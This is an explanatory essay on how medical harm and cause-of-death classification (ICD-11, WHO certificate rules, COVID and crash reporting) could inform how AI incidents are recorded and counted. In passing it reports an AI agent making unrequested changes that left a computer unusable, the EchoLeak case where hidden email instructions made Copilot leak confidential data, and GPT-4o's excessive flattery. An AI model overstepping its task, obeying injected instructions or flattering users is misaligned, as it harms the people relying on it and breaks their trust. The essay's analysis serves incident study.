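| Device comes loose | PL12.4 | QA62 |
| Mismatched blood | PL14.3 | QA83 |
| Problem with clinical software | PL14.8 | QA88 |
| Incorrect diagnosis | PL14.9 | QA89 |
| Fall | PL14.E | QA8E |

Coders need to record a harm and a cause with each code in the middle column, but can use those on the right alone. WHO also separates the pairs with exclusion notes. According to *PL13.0 Overdose of substance, as mode of injury or harm* on the medical coding website Find-A-Code, the entry for harmful overdoses excludes QA70, so a coder should not record one overdose as both harmful and harmless.

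Some codes for harmful events have no matching code for events without harm. PL13.2, the code for the patient who hallucinated on a correct dose of mefloquine, cannot have one because a correct dose that harms nobody is ordinary treatment.

Eastwood and colleagues call Mrs Smith's fall a near miss. In WHO's patient safety terms it was a no-harm incident, because the event reached her. They also use "near miss" for the case of Mr Brown, who took a double dose of a statin (a cholesterol drug) for two weeks because he was taking it under both its generic and trade names. This too was a no-harm incident in WHO's terms, because the extra doses reached him but caused no ill effects.

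Find-A-Code's *QA70 Overdose of substance without injury or harm* defines a harmless overdose as one in which a patient "is given more of a prescribed drug" than intended. QA70 does not apply if a nurse notices the mistake before giving the drug, so a hospital that used its QA70 total to count near misses would leave out the mistakes its staff caught in time.

### A tenfold dose, given or caught

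Suppose a hospital's AI tool drafts a prescription for a patient with diabetes and writes ten times the intended dose of an antidiabetic drug. A doctor signs the prescription, a nurse gives the drug, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low. If the record says that the overdose caused this, the answers to all three questions are yes and the code is 5A21.Z/PL00&XM8S35/PL13.0, the same as for the human error described earlier. The code does not show that software wrote the dose or how large the overdose was.

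The coder could add PL14.8, for a problem with clinical software. WHO pairs this mode with the cause code PL10, for other aspects of care, so the longer version would be 5A21.Z/PL00&XM8S35/PL13.0/PL10/PL14.8. Januel and colleagues' catheter example, which combines modes from three groups, suggests that coders can mix groups. But PL14.8 covers every kind of clinical software, so a count based on it would combine AI errors with server crashes. Find-A-Code's *XE85E Computer software problem* lists more specific extension codes, including one for a "program or algorithm execution problem", but that code does not distinguish AI from other programs either.

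Suppose that a pharmacist notices the dose and corrects it before anyone gives the drug. The answer to the third question is no, which leads to Chapter 24, but none of the specific codes fits well. QA70 does not apply because the patient never received the overdose. Find-A-Code's *QA88 Problem with clinical software without injury or harm* defines that code as a malfunction "causing interruption" in the processing of orders, results or other data, but the AI tool produced a normal-looking prescription with the wrong dose and interrupted nothing. That leaves QA8Y, the residual category for other circumstances without harm. Even QA8Y is doubtful, because its title refers to circumstances "influencing the episode of care", and a mistake corrected in the pharmacy may not have influenced the patient's care.

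ICD-11 works better for a third outcome, in which the patient receives the overdose but comes to no harm. The table compares all three.

| What happens to the dose | ICD-11 | WHO's patient safety terms | OECD | AIID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient receives it and is injured | 5A21.Z/PL00&XM8S35/PL13.0, plus PL10/PL14.8 for the software | Harmful incident | Incident, or serious incident if the injury is serious | Incident |
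| The patient receives it and is unharmed | QA70 | No-harm incident | Serious hazard | Probably an incident |
| A pharmacist catches it | QA8Y at best | Near miss | Serious hazard | Incident |

Under the OECD's definitions, the caught dose is a serious hazard because such an overdose could kill. It is an incident under AIID's rules because the pharmacist who stopped it is outside the AI system. The middle case is less certain there, because nobody stepped in and the patient was lucky.

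### Harm status as a separate field

The AI tool made the same mistake in all three cases. A database could therefore describe that mistake once, with the system, the drug and the dose, and record the result in a separate harm status field. The OECD could select the records where harm occurred, and AIID could select all of them, from the same descriptions. A second field would have to show whether the event reached anyone, since harm status alone cannot distinguish a patient whom the mistake reached but did not harm from one whose pharmacist caught it first.

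ICD-11 lists mishaps twice, once with harm and once without, rather than recording harm in a separate field. The result is much the same, but the code QA70 still means a harmless overdose if someone copies it into a spreadsheet without the other columns, whereas a separate field can get lost or stay blank. However, WHO has to keep the two lists consistent, and coders have to replace a code if harm emerges later.

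In one of WHO's examples, a doctor removed a lump from a man's skin, and it later emerged that the doctor had hepatitis C and that the patient had caught it. If a coder had originally used QA52 to record a failure of sterile precautions without harm, that code would now be wrong, and the coder would have to replace it with codes for the infection, the procedure and the mode. With a separate field for harm, an editor would change the harm status to "occurred" and leave the description of the event alone. A separate field suits AI incidents better, because a lawsuit or a study may reveal harm years after the first report.

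ICD-11's no-harm codes also have no equivalent of the harm status "unknown". WHO's guide describes the block as covering events "without documented injury or harm", but the individual code titles omit "documented" and read "without injury or harm". A coder who finds no mention of harm in a sparse record therefore has to choose a code that records the event as having caused none.

WHO has a better solution elsewhere in Chapter 24. In one example, a child is playing with an empty paracetamol bottle, and doctors establish that the child swallowed nothing. The coder uses QA02.5, the code for a suspected toxic effect that has been ruled out. An AI database could similarly use "did not occur" only if somebody had checked.

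The decision tree does not cover a danger that has not yet led to an event, because it begins with something that happened to a patient. Suppose an engineer discovers that the AI tool will misplace the decimal point in prescriptions for small children, before anyone has used it for a child. There is no event to code. Chapter 24 does not cover this flaw either, because the dangers it includes, such as a family history of eye disease, are facts about a particular patient rather than about software. A hospital could record the flaw in a register of its AI systems, but not as an event with the harm status "did not occur".

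### How coders performed in field trials

*A World Health Organization field trial assessing a proposed ICD-11 framework* (Forster, Bernard and colleagues, 2017) tested an early version of the model on 45 short case descriptions. Members of WHO's advisory group on quality and safety classified them independently online. A part of the model counted as classifiable if more than half of the raters could assign a code. This measures whether the raters could find a code, but not whether they chose the same one.

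The raters could classify the harm in 31 of the 45 cases. They could also classify the cause and mode in 20 of those, so the full model worked for 44% of cases. It worked well for clear sequences, such as a mistake in giving a drug, and badly for conditions such as pressure ulcers, where the cause was uncertain. No harm was evident in the other 14 cases, and the raters could classify the cause and mode in only five of them. Forster and colleagues mentioned extra codes for harmless events as a possible remedy. ICD-11 now has such codes, but this trial can't show how well they work.

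Southern and colleagues later cited this trial when they wrote that pilot testing had demonstrated "comprehensive concept coverage". That description is generous, because the model fully described fewer than half of the cases, and especially since the raters belonged to the group that had developed it.

A much larger trial in Calgary used 3,011 real hospital records, according to Eastwood, Khair and Southern. Six coding specialists recoded stays at three hospitals in ICD-11, and nurses separately reviewed the patients' charts. The early results on harm cover 1,009 records from the first hospital.

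In *Advancing data collection of hospital-related harms*, Eastwood, Southern and colleagues compared the new codes with the hospital's existing ICD-10 data. The ICD-10 data showed harm in 128 records, and the ICD-11 coders found it in 88. Given the reported sensitivity of 31.3%, only about 40 records were in both groups. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, works out to about 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ICD-10 data are a weak standard for comparison because hospitals often fail to code harm.

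Nurses who have read the whole chart should be a better standard, but the coders did not match them closely either. In a companion abstract, Eastwood, Southern and colleagues report that coders and nurses both found harm in 49 charts (37%) and both found none in 797 (91%). The coders and nurses also differed over causes and modes. The counts in the two abstracts are not fully consistent, and both abstracts were preliminary, so the percentages are approximate.

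A later paper on the trial, *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, reports a kappa of 0.88 between coders after they had practised on 60 charts. But this measures agreement only on the broad category of the patient's main condition, so coders could agree on why a patient was in hospital and still miss most of the harm that the nurses found. The paper suggests that they may have missed it because neither team received a definition of each harm. A database could avoid this problem by defining each harm before its coders start work.

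Two pharmacists did much better with narrower material in *Documentation of Drug-Related Problems with ICD-11*. They coded 100 drug-related problems and initially agreed on 88%, and a third reviewer settled the rest. Both had completed WHO's training, and they started from problems that someone had already identified, whereas the Calgary coders had to find the harm in a full hospital record. Most reports in AI incident databases resemble the pharmacists' material, because a journalist has already picked out what went wrong. The Calgary results are a better guide to what would happen if investigators searched an AI system's logs for harm that nobody had reported.

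## How one cause is chosen for each death

ICD-11's model for harm in health care lets a coder list several causes for one harm, but a national mortality table allows only one cause per death, because otherwise its rows would add up to more deaths than there were. Tables from different countries are comparable only if every country picks that cause in the same way.

According to WHO's *Cause of death*, an international conference agreed in 1948 to count each death under its underlying cause. This is the condition that began the chain of events ending in death or, if the person died of an injury, the accident or act of violence that caused it. The reason is that public health measures save lives by breaking the chain of events that leads to death, and breaking it at the start prevents everything that follows.

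### The death certificate

WHO recommends one form for all countries. Part 1 has four lines. On line (a), the doctor writes the condition that led directly to death, on line (b) whatever caused that condition, and so on down the page. The underlying cause should be on the lowest line used. Part 2 is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not part of this chain. The doctor also notes how long before death each condition began.

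*Medical certification of cause of death* (2017), a University of Melbourne guide for doctors, describes a 60-year-old woman with high blood pressure who had been vomiting for a week. Surgeons found a strangulated femoral hernia, in which a loop of bowel gets trapped near the groin and loses its blood supply, and the bowel had perforated. After the operation she developed peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, and died. Her certificate looks like this:

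| Line | Condition | Time from onset to death |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Peritonitis | 2 days |
| 1(b), causing (a) | Bowel perforation | 1 week |
| 1(c), causing (b) | Strangulated femoral hernia | 1 week |
| 1(d) | | |
| 2 | Hypertension | Unknown |

The guide's other example is a young man who died of shock from multiple fractures after a truck hit him. His underlying cause of death is "pedestrian hit by truck", not the fractures. A count of fatal fractures might help a hospital plan surgery, but it would not show a transport ministry how many people trucks had killed.

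### The certifier and the coder

The doctor who signs the certificate, known as the certifier, decides what killed the patient. This takes clinical judgement, and WHO forbids lists of suggested causes on electronic forms because the lists would narrow the range of diagnoses.

The coder, who never sees the patient, gives an ICD code to every condition on the certificate and then applies WHO's rules to select one as the cause of death. Coders should accept the certifier's account of what caused what unless the rules specifically reject it. They must follow the rules even when these look medically wrong. WHO asks countries to report apparent errors rather than correct them alone, because a correction made in one country would make its figures less comparable with other countries' figures.

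### The rules on two certificates

The rules have two stages. Steps SP1 to SP8 find the starting point of the chain, and steps M1 to M4 check whether to modify it. On a well-completed certificate, such as the one for the woman with the hernia, the rules confirm what the doctor wrote.

Another certificate, which WHO uses as an example, takes more work. The doctor has written liver metastases (cancer that has spread to the liver) on line (a), cerebral infarction (a stroke) on line (b) and atherosclerosis (narrowed arteries) on line (c), with stomach cancer in Part 2. Read literally, this order means that the stroke caused the cancer in the liver.

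| Step | What the coder checks | Hernia certificate | Liver metastases certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP1 | Is there only one condition? | No | No |
| SP2 | Did the doctor use only one line of Part 1? | No | No |
| SP3 | Could the first condition on the lowest line have caused everything above it? | Yes: take the hernia and go to SP6 | No: atherosclerosis cannot cause liver metastases |
| SP4 | Does any other chain in Part 1 lead to line (a)? | Skip | No: a stroke cannot cause liver metastases |
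| SP5 | If there is no chain, take the condition on line (a) | Skip | Take liver metastases |
| SP6 | Did another condition on the certificate obviously cause this one? | No | Yes: take stomach cancer |
| SP7 | Is the condition ill-defined? | No | No |
| SP8 | Is it unlikely to cause death? | No | No |
| M1–M3 | Does a special instruction or a more specific term change the choice? | No | No |
| M4 | Is it an injury, a poisoning or a result of medical treatment, or was the patient pregnant? | No | No |
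| Result | | Strangulated femoral hernia | Stomach cancer |

Under the rules, the coder could choose stomach cancer for the second certificate only because the doctor had mentioned it in Part 2. Without that entry, the coder would have stopped at liver metastases, and the statistics would not show where the cancer began.

The chosen cause sometimes depends on the order in which a doctor lists two conditions. In another of WHO's examples, a patient died of pneumonia. Line (b) gives both a hip fracture and heart failure, and line (c) gives both tripping on a carpet and coronary atherosclerosis. If the doctor wrote "hip fracture" first on line (b), the chain starts with the trip on the carpet, and the death counts as an accident. If "heart failure" comes first, the chain starts with coronary atherosclerosis, and the death counts as heart disease. This is arbitrary, but coders in different countries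 will reach the same answer from the same certificate.

The modification steps can move the underlying cause away from the start of the chain. If a certificate shows a heart attack due to coronary atherosclerosis, which was itself due to generalized atherosclerosis, the starting point is generalized atherosclerosis. Special instructions then replace it with coronary atherosclerosis, and then with the heart attack, the last event in the chain. WHO explains that the rules aim for the most useful statistics and may favour a condition's importance for public health over medical correctness. A table that put most heart attacks and many strokes under atherosclerosis would be less useful to a health ministry.

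Another rule deals with minor complaints. In one WHO example, a patient took too much paracetamol for a migraine and died of liver failure. The chain starts with the migraine, but migraine is on a list of conditions unlikely to cause death, so the coder selects the liver failure as a reaction to the treatment.

### What the software does

Applying these rules by hand is slow. Before 2016, it took 30 coders in the Philippines two to three years to code about 580,000 certificates (Gamage, Talan-Reolalas and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of the implementation of the Iris automated coding system*).

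The United States, which has about three million deaths a year, has used MedCoder since June 2022. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes how the system works on its *MedCoder* page. The software first corrects spelling and standardizes variant terms. A machine learning model, trained on several years of coded certificates, then assigns ICD-10 codes to the common conditions. ACME, an older program without machine learning, applies the rules to select the underlying cause.

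HHS's *MedCoder*, an entry in the US health department's inventory of AI systems, reports that the share of deaths coded automatically rose from 70–75% to over 85%. CDC's *A Timelier Understanding of Death* puts it at nearly 90%. The software passes complex causes, and those it often gets wrong, to trained coders called nosologists. At 90%, people still have to code or review about 300,000 deaths a year.

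WHO has its own tool, DORIS, for selecting the cause of death under ICD-11. UNESCAP's *WHO Launches Upgraded DORIS Tool to Enhance Global Mortality Data* (2025) describes a version that shows the logic of each step, so a reviewer who disagrees with a result can find the rule that produced it.

Both systems use fixed rules to choose the cause, and a statistics office that changes a rule can apply the new one to the codes it already has. AIM's language models both read the news reports and apply the OECD's definitions, so if the OECD changed its definition of a hazard, it would have to run the models over the old articles again.

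### What one cause leaves out

Suppose an 85-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure develops heart failure and dies in hospital. If the coder selects diabetes as the cause of death, the heart failure does not appear in the table, although the hospital spent his last days treating it.

*Status and perspectives of hospital mortality in a public urban Hellenic hospital* (Papadopoulos, Papaefthymiou et al., 2008) measured this effect among 5,836 deaths at a hospital in Piraeus, Greece. Heart failure was the underlying cause of 462 deaths. Another 76 patients treated for heart failure were counted under diabetes, and 18 under hypertensive diseases. In total, 556 of the patients who died had been treated for heart failure, a fifth more than the count by underlying cause. Counts by underlying cause are reasonably useful for planning diabetes prevention, but they are a poor basis for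 deciding how many heart specialists a hospital needs.

Such patients are typical in old age. *Accuracy of Death Certificates and Assessment of Factors for Misclassification* (Mieno, Tanaka and colleagues, 2016) studied 450 people who died at a geriatric hospital in Tokyo, at an average age of almost 80. Half of them had at least three major conditions.

Coders give a code to everything on the certificate, so multiple-cause data recovers some of what is lost when only one cause is counted. *How many deaths and how many causes?*, from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, reports that 79% of Australian deaths in 2023 had more than one recorded cause and 24% had five or more. Coronary heart disease was the underlying cause of 10% of deaths in 2022 but appeared somewhere on the certificate in 20%. The number of deaths involving hypertension was 35 times the number with hypertension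 as the underlying cause. Sepsis, which often develops as a complication of another illness, was the third most common direct cause but did not feature as an underlying cause.

Counting every mention has drawbacks too. The total far exceeds the number of deaths and depends on how much each certifier wrote. In Australia, deaths from accidents and other external causes have an average of 5.4 recorded causes, compared with 3.3 for all deaths, partly because coroners investigate them in detail and list every injury or toxic substance. *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia* also tests a compromise that gives each cause a weight. This can keep the total equal to the number of deaths, but somebody has to decide how to divide a death between diabetes and heart failure.

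### An AI incident on the same form

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an event from 2024 that shows what would happen if AI databases copied the certificate. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) built on Anthropic's Claude model. Shlegeris asked it to connect to another computer on the network, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent made changes to the computer that nobody had requested and left it unusable. A certificate for the computer might read:

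| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1(a) | Computer unusable |
| 1(b), causing (a) | Agent changed the system without being asked |
| 1(c), causing (b) | User asked the agent to connect to the computer |
| 2 | Agent could run commands without approval; nobody was watching |

Under step SP3, the starting point is the user's request, since it led to everything above it. A table of AI incidents would therefore attribute the incident to the user and leave out the agent's permissions and the lack of supervision. That would help little with prevention, because asking software to connect to a computer is ordinary, and a tool that required approval before changing the system could have broken the chain much more easily. The migraine rule gives a better result. The request resembles the migraine, a minor problem treated with a powerful remedy, so a coder would select the agent's unrequested changes instead.

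The certificate also omits training. Something in the model's training may have made it more likely to go beyond its instructions, but finding out would probably require Anthropic's help. Even if the certifier knew, training could not go on line (d), because it did not cause the user's request. It would have to share line (c) with the request, and whichever the certifier wrote first would become the starting point, just as the order of "hip fracture" and "heart failure" settled the pneumonia case. A developer filling in the form would have a reason to list the user's request first, whereas doctors seldom have so much at stake in the order of two diseases.

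A rule that always chose training would be no better. Every incident involving a trained model would have the same cause, as all deaths would if doctors traced them back to birth. Doctors have a convention about where to stop. In AIHW's example of a smoker who died of lung cancer, the chain of causes starts with the cancer, and smoking goes in Part 2 of the death certificate. Nobody has agreed on a similar stopping point for AI incidents.

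Some AI failures may have no single starting point. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said, in an explanation Ezell and colleagues quote, that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

### A framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that comes closer to a causal chain than the public databases do. It borrows from methods for investigating accidents in aviation and other industries, and sorts the causes of an incident into three groups:

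- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular use, such as a vague request, excessive access to tools or a web page containing malicious instructions.
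- **Cognitive errors** are failures in what the agent did with its inputs. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen a bad plan or carried out a good plan badly. The term describes observable behaviour and does not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come immediately before the incident. The framework orders these groups, but it does not rank the causes within a group or select one for a statistical table. Ezell and colleagues also let investigators put a factor under system, context or both, depending on which helps them find a remedy. Like WHO, they want to find a point where someone can intervene. An investigator can recommend three remedies for one incident, but a statistician who put the incident in three rows would count it three times.

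Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to filter the instructions or the harmful output, and the contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain because Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. An investigator would need Copilot's activity logs and any record of the model's reasoning to settle this, and neither was public.

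### Why AI databases have no certificate

Public AI databases have no equivalent of the doctor who certifies a death. That doctor can usually consult the patient's records or ask the family, while AIID's editors mostly have news articles. AIID's annotators attributed a South Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", a broad technical label. According to Ezell and colleagues, fuller information could show a more precise cause, such as biased training due to poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

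Families need a death certificate to hold a burial and settle an inheritance, so most countries with working registration systems get one for nearly every death. But a company can keep running an AI system after an incident without explaining the cause to anyone, unless a reporting law applies.

The evidence may also disappear. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. If a lawsuit revealed a harm three years later, the logs might no longer exist.

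European regulators have come closest to asking for the AI equivalent of a death certificate. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, would have companies report the "chain of events" behind a serious incident and analyse its root causes. Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what evidence to use. Without common rules, two companies could describe identical failures and name different causes.

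An AI database could still copy medicine's practice of recording multiple causes. Each record could list every known contributor, what it led to, and whether the evidence came from logs, a company statement or a journalist. "Unknown" would be a common entry, particularly for training. The database should not select a single cause yet, because public sources show what users did far more often than how developers trained the model, and the totals for each cause would mainly reflect that difference. If developers later open their logs to investigators, statisticians could agree on a selection rule and apply it to old and new records.

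## Disputed deaths and disputed AI harms

The rules for selecting an underlying cause start from what a doctor has written on the death certificate, so they can't settle whether a disease or event belonged there. Health officials have argued about this in public. England counted COVID-19 deaths by the time since a positive test, and the United States counted maternal deaths partly by a checkbox. Puerto Rico's official toll for Hurricane Maria rose from 64 to 2,975 after researchers looked at total deaths instead of individual certificates. AI regulators and the people who run AI databases face the same choices, usually with less evidence.

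### England's 28-day limit

On 29 April 2020, Public Health England (PHE) took over the daily count of people who had died after a positive COVID-19 test. It matched its list of positive tests against hospital notifications, health service records and death registrations, and counted every match, whatever the cause of death. Officials chose this method to avoid underestimating the toll, according to *Behind the headlines* (2020), on the blog of PHE's successor, UKHSA. Seghezzo, Allen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comparison of two COVID-19 mortality measures used during the pandemic response* that the method was also fast. The count ran about three days behind the deaths, while figures from death certificates came out about 11 days after registration.

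Public Health England's count of COVID-19 deaths had no time limit, so it included someone who tested positive in March and died of cancer in July. On 12 August 2020, the UK's governments agreed to publish only deaths within 28 days of a positive test. *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths* (Heneghan and Oke, 2020) reports that this reduced England's total by 13%, from 42,072 to 36,695. July's deaths fell by 72%, from 2,086 to 574. The old method had inflated the recent figures most, and people were using those figures to judge whether the epidemic was fading.

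The new limit also removed many genuine cases. PHE examined 4,219 deaths that a 28-day limit would exclude and found COVID-19 on the death certificate in 54% of them. According to a comment published by the Science Media Centre (2020), the share fell from 73% for deaths 29 to 42 days after the test to 48% for days 43 to 60 and about 30% after that. Nothing in these figures makes day 28 a natural boundary. The UK government's *New UK-wide methodology agreed to record COVID-19 deaths* (2020) mentions that academics at the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine had asked for a 21-day limit. PHE acknowledged that there was no agreed cut-off and added a second measure, which counted deaths within 60 days and any later death with COVID-19 on the certificate. The second measure removed only 1,668 deaths from the original total.

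WHO's *International Guidelines for Certification and Classification (Coding) of COVID-19* (2020) had already set a rule with no time limit. A death is due to COVID-19 if it results from a "clinically compatible illness" in a probable or confirmed case. The exceptions are deaths with a clear alternative cause that cannot be related to the disease, such as an injury, and deaths after a complete recovery, so someone has to look at each case. In one of WHO's examples, a patient with COVID-19 dies of shock after a car accident. The doctor may mention COVID-19 in Part 2 of the certificate if it made the injuries worse, but the death is not due to COVID-19. England's daily count would have included this patient if the positive test was recent enough.

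Seghezzo and colleagues later checked the 28-day count against death certificates for March 2020 to December 2022. The totals were close, with 177,253 deaths in the 28-day count and 183,618 certificates that mentioned COVID-19, but only 144,886 deaths were in both. The 28-day count missed almost 39,000 deaths that doctors had linked to the disease, and its total was close only because it also included about 32,000 that they had not.

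The limit's accuracy also changed over time. In March and April 2020 it missed many deaths because few people outside hospitals could get a test. After testing expanded, more than 90% of the deaths it counted also had COVID-19 on the death certificate. This share dropped sharply in early 2022 and stayed between 40% and 50% for the rest of the year. The rule had hardly changed, but the Omicron variant was milder, most people had some immunity, and about half of England's population caught the virus between December 2021 and April 2022. Many people who died of something else had therefore recently tested positive, which is a problem with any time limit when exposure is common.

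Certificates are also an imperfect check. Seghezzo and colleagues suggest that doctors may have become less likely to write COVID-19 on them as awareness faded. The opposite happened in 2005 with MRSA, a drug-resistant infection. Reported deaths jumped after press coverage and an instruction from England's Chief Medical Officer.

### Thirty seconds before a crash

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses a much shorter window for cars. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches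 the road. An attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement, even if the car rejected the attempt.

Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the car had an automated driving system, the five-day deadline also applies when a vehicle is towed away. Companies report less serious crashes involving these systems, such as those with more than $1,000 of property damage, in a monthly report.

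A company must report a crash like this even if nobody has decided that the system caused it. If a speeding van hits a driverless taxi waiting at a red light and the van's driver goes to hospital, the taxi's operator must report the crash. This makes sense because NHTSA wants to find crashes that may need investigation, and a company that had to admit fault first would have a reason to stay silent. Counting any system in use during the 30 seconds before a crash also stops a company from leaving out a crash because the system handed control back just before impact.

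The window suits driving better than the 28-day window suited COVID-19, because a steering or braking error usually leads to a crash within seconds. But it still misses slower effects. A driver might stop paying attention during an hour of assisted driving, switch the system off and drift out of the lane 40 seconds later. The rule would exclude the resulting crash, even though the system may have contributed to it.

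A company can report only the crashes it knows about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some manufacturers receive detailed data from their cars almost immediately, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner tells them that driver assistance was on. A company with better data can therefore look more dangerous. England's daily count of COVID-19 deaths had the same problem early in the pandemic, when it left out people who died without being tested. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected that the amended order does not meaningfully address underreporting. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* sought approval in May 2026 to collect the reports for another three years.

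NHTSA publishes companies' reports largely as submitted, without verifying them, so a total from this data includes all reported crashes with a system engaged, whether or not the system caused them. Seghezzo and colleagues' comparison suggests that investigators could narrow this gap by taking a random sample of reported crashes each year, judging whether the system contributed to each one, and publishing the share in which it did. If that share fell as more cars had driver assistance, as the comparable share did for COVID-19 deaths under Omicron, readers would know that the same total now represented fewer crashes to which a system had contributed.

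### The pregnancy checkbox and AIID's "implicated"

A maternal death is a death during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause related to the pregnancy or its management and not from an accidental or incidental cause. Doctors used to leave the pregnancy off many death certificates, so in 2003 the standard US certificate gained a checkbox asking whether a woman had been pregnant at death or in the year before it. States adopted the checkbox over more than a decade, and the national maternal mortality rate rose as more states did so.

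The pregnancy checkbox on death certificates caught maternal deaths that doctors would have missed, but certifiers also ticked it by mistake, including for women too old to have been pregnant. Even a low error rate can greatly inflate the count. Suppose 50,000 women of childbearing age die in a year, and 500 of these are maternal deaths. If certifiers wrongly tick the box for just 1% of the other deaths, they add 495 false cases and almost double the count.

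US statisticians responded by ignoring the box for women aged 45 and over unless the certificate also mentioned a pregnancy. In 2024 the epidemiologist K. S. Joseph and colleagues counted only deaths whose certificates mentioned pregnancy among the causes, whatever the box said, and found little change in the rate over two decades. The CDC objected that this method misses many real maternal deaths. Both criticisms can be right, because a method that misses about the same share of deaths every year gives too low a rate but may still show the trend correctly. The checkbox probably gave a more complete count in the end, but its gradual introduction made the trend unreliable.

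AIID's definition of an incident is similarly loose, requiring only that an AI system be "implicated". Paeth and colleagues explain that it would be difficult to require that the system caused the harm, because editors would need to know that the harm would not have happened without it, and sometimes they cannot find that out from any source. Under the looser test, they can still record the event.

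The drawback is that the word covers very different roles. AIID's Incident 1375 concerns an allegation that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities after its internal systems flagged violent conversations with a user, who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran this case through eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. They discarded it because the AI was a possible way to detect the danger rather than part of the chain of causes. Keeping the case in the database helps people study how companies handle warnings, but anyone counting deaths caused by AI would have to exclude it.

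As AI spreads, more events will involve it incidentally, and a loose test for inclusion will admit more of them, much as the pregnancy checkbox let in deaths where it was ticked by mistake. To address this, WHO's certificate includes questions on whether and when the woman was pregnant, and a separate question, "Did the pregnancy contribute to the death?", with the options yes, no and unknown. AIID could keep "implicated" as its condition for entry and add a field for whether the system contributed to the harm.

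### Sixty-four deaths or 2,975

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017 and left much of the island without electricity for months. The official toll of 64 relied on death certificates that linked a death to the storm. This method worked for someone killed by a falling wall, but less well for a patient whose oxygen machine lost power three weeks later, because a doctor might write only "respiratory failure". Doctors also had little training in certifying deaths after a disaster.

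Researchers at George Washington University, commissioned by the government, instead estimated how many people would have died between September 2017 and February 2018 without the hurricane, and subtracted this from the number who did die. Their estimate allowed for age, season and the many residents who had left the island. The difference was 2,975 deaths, more than 46 times the official toll. The government adopted the new figure in August 2018.

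The calculation is simple:

*excess deaths = observed deaths − deaths expected without the event*

If a town expects 100 deaths and has 150, the excess is 50, but nobody can tell which 50 deaths were the excess ones. For any one person who died, the method gives only a rough probability that the storm killed them, about one in three on the simplest assumptions. The excess also depends on the model of what would have happened without the storm, and it includes the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. These limits were acceptable for Hurricane Maria because the storm arrived on a known date, hit a whole island, and was so destructive that no other explanation could account for most of the rise.

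Conditions are rarely this clear for AI harms. Paeth and colleagues discuss Incident 348, in which YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, although the effect on public debate could be serious. To estimate the excess, researchers would have to measure that damage and consider what people would have watched and believed under another system. AIID records the case without such an estimate. The harm is easier to trace in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, even though it affected far more people than any ordinary incident. A discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud, so investigators could identify the families from the files.

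Gomez and colleagues call some diffuse harms "standing conditions", meaning low-level harms that continue across a large population with no clear start or end. One of their examples is psychological harm from chatbots. A single conversation can't show whether the harm would have happened without the AI, so a rule that examines incidents one at a time may never detect it. Gomez and colleagues found the same difficulty with the sexualized images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. That comparison is less convincing, because nobody doubts which system produced each image. The difficulty there is instead in judging how severe the harm from a single image is, and their framework worked well once it was applied to the images together.

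Their proposal for standing conditions borrows from finance, where regulators and banks expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, companies would agree on categories of harm, then monitor them and report when the rate rises abnormally above its baseline. This resembles the method used after Maria, except that it would run continuously.

A rising rate would still not prove that chatbots were to blame. Companies can count worrying conversations, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published estimates, but an increase may mean that more distressed people are turning to chatbots for help. A better test would use a change with a known date, such as a new safeguard. If a company introduced the safeguard for a random half of its users and later compared how the two groups fared, it could estimate how much harm the safeguard prevented without having to determine the cause of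 any individual case. That would require data on what happened to users after they logged off, which companies mostly lack.

### Suicides after conversations with chatbots

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT talked with him about suicide for months, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. In its response that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said that he had had suicidal thoughts before using ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

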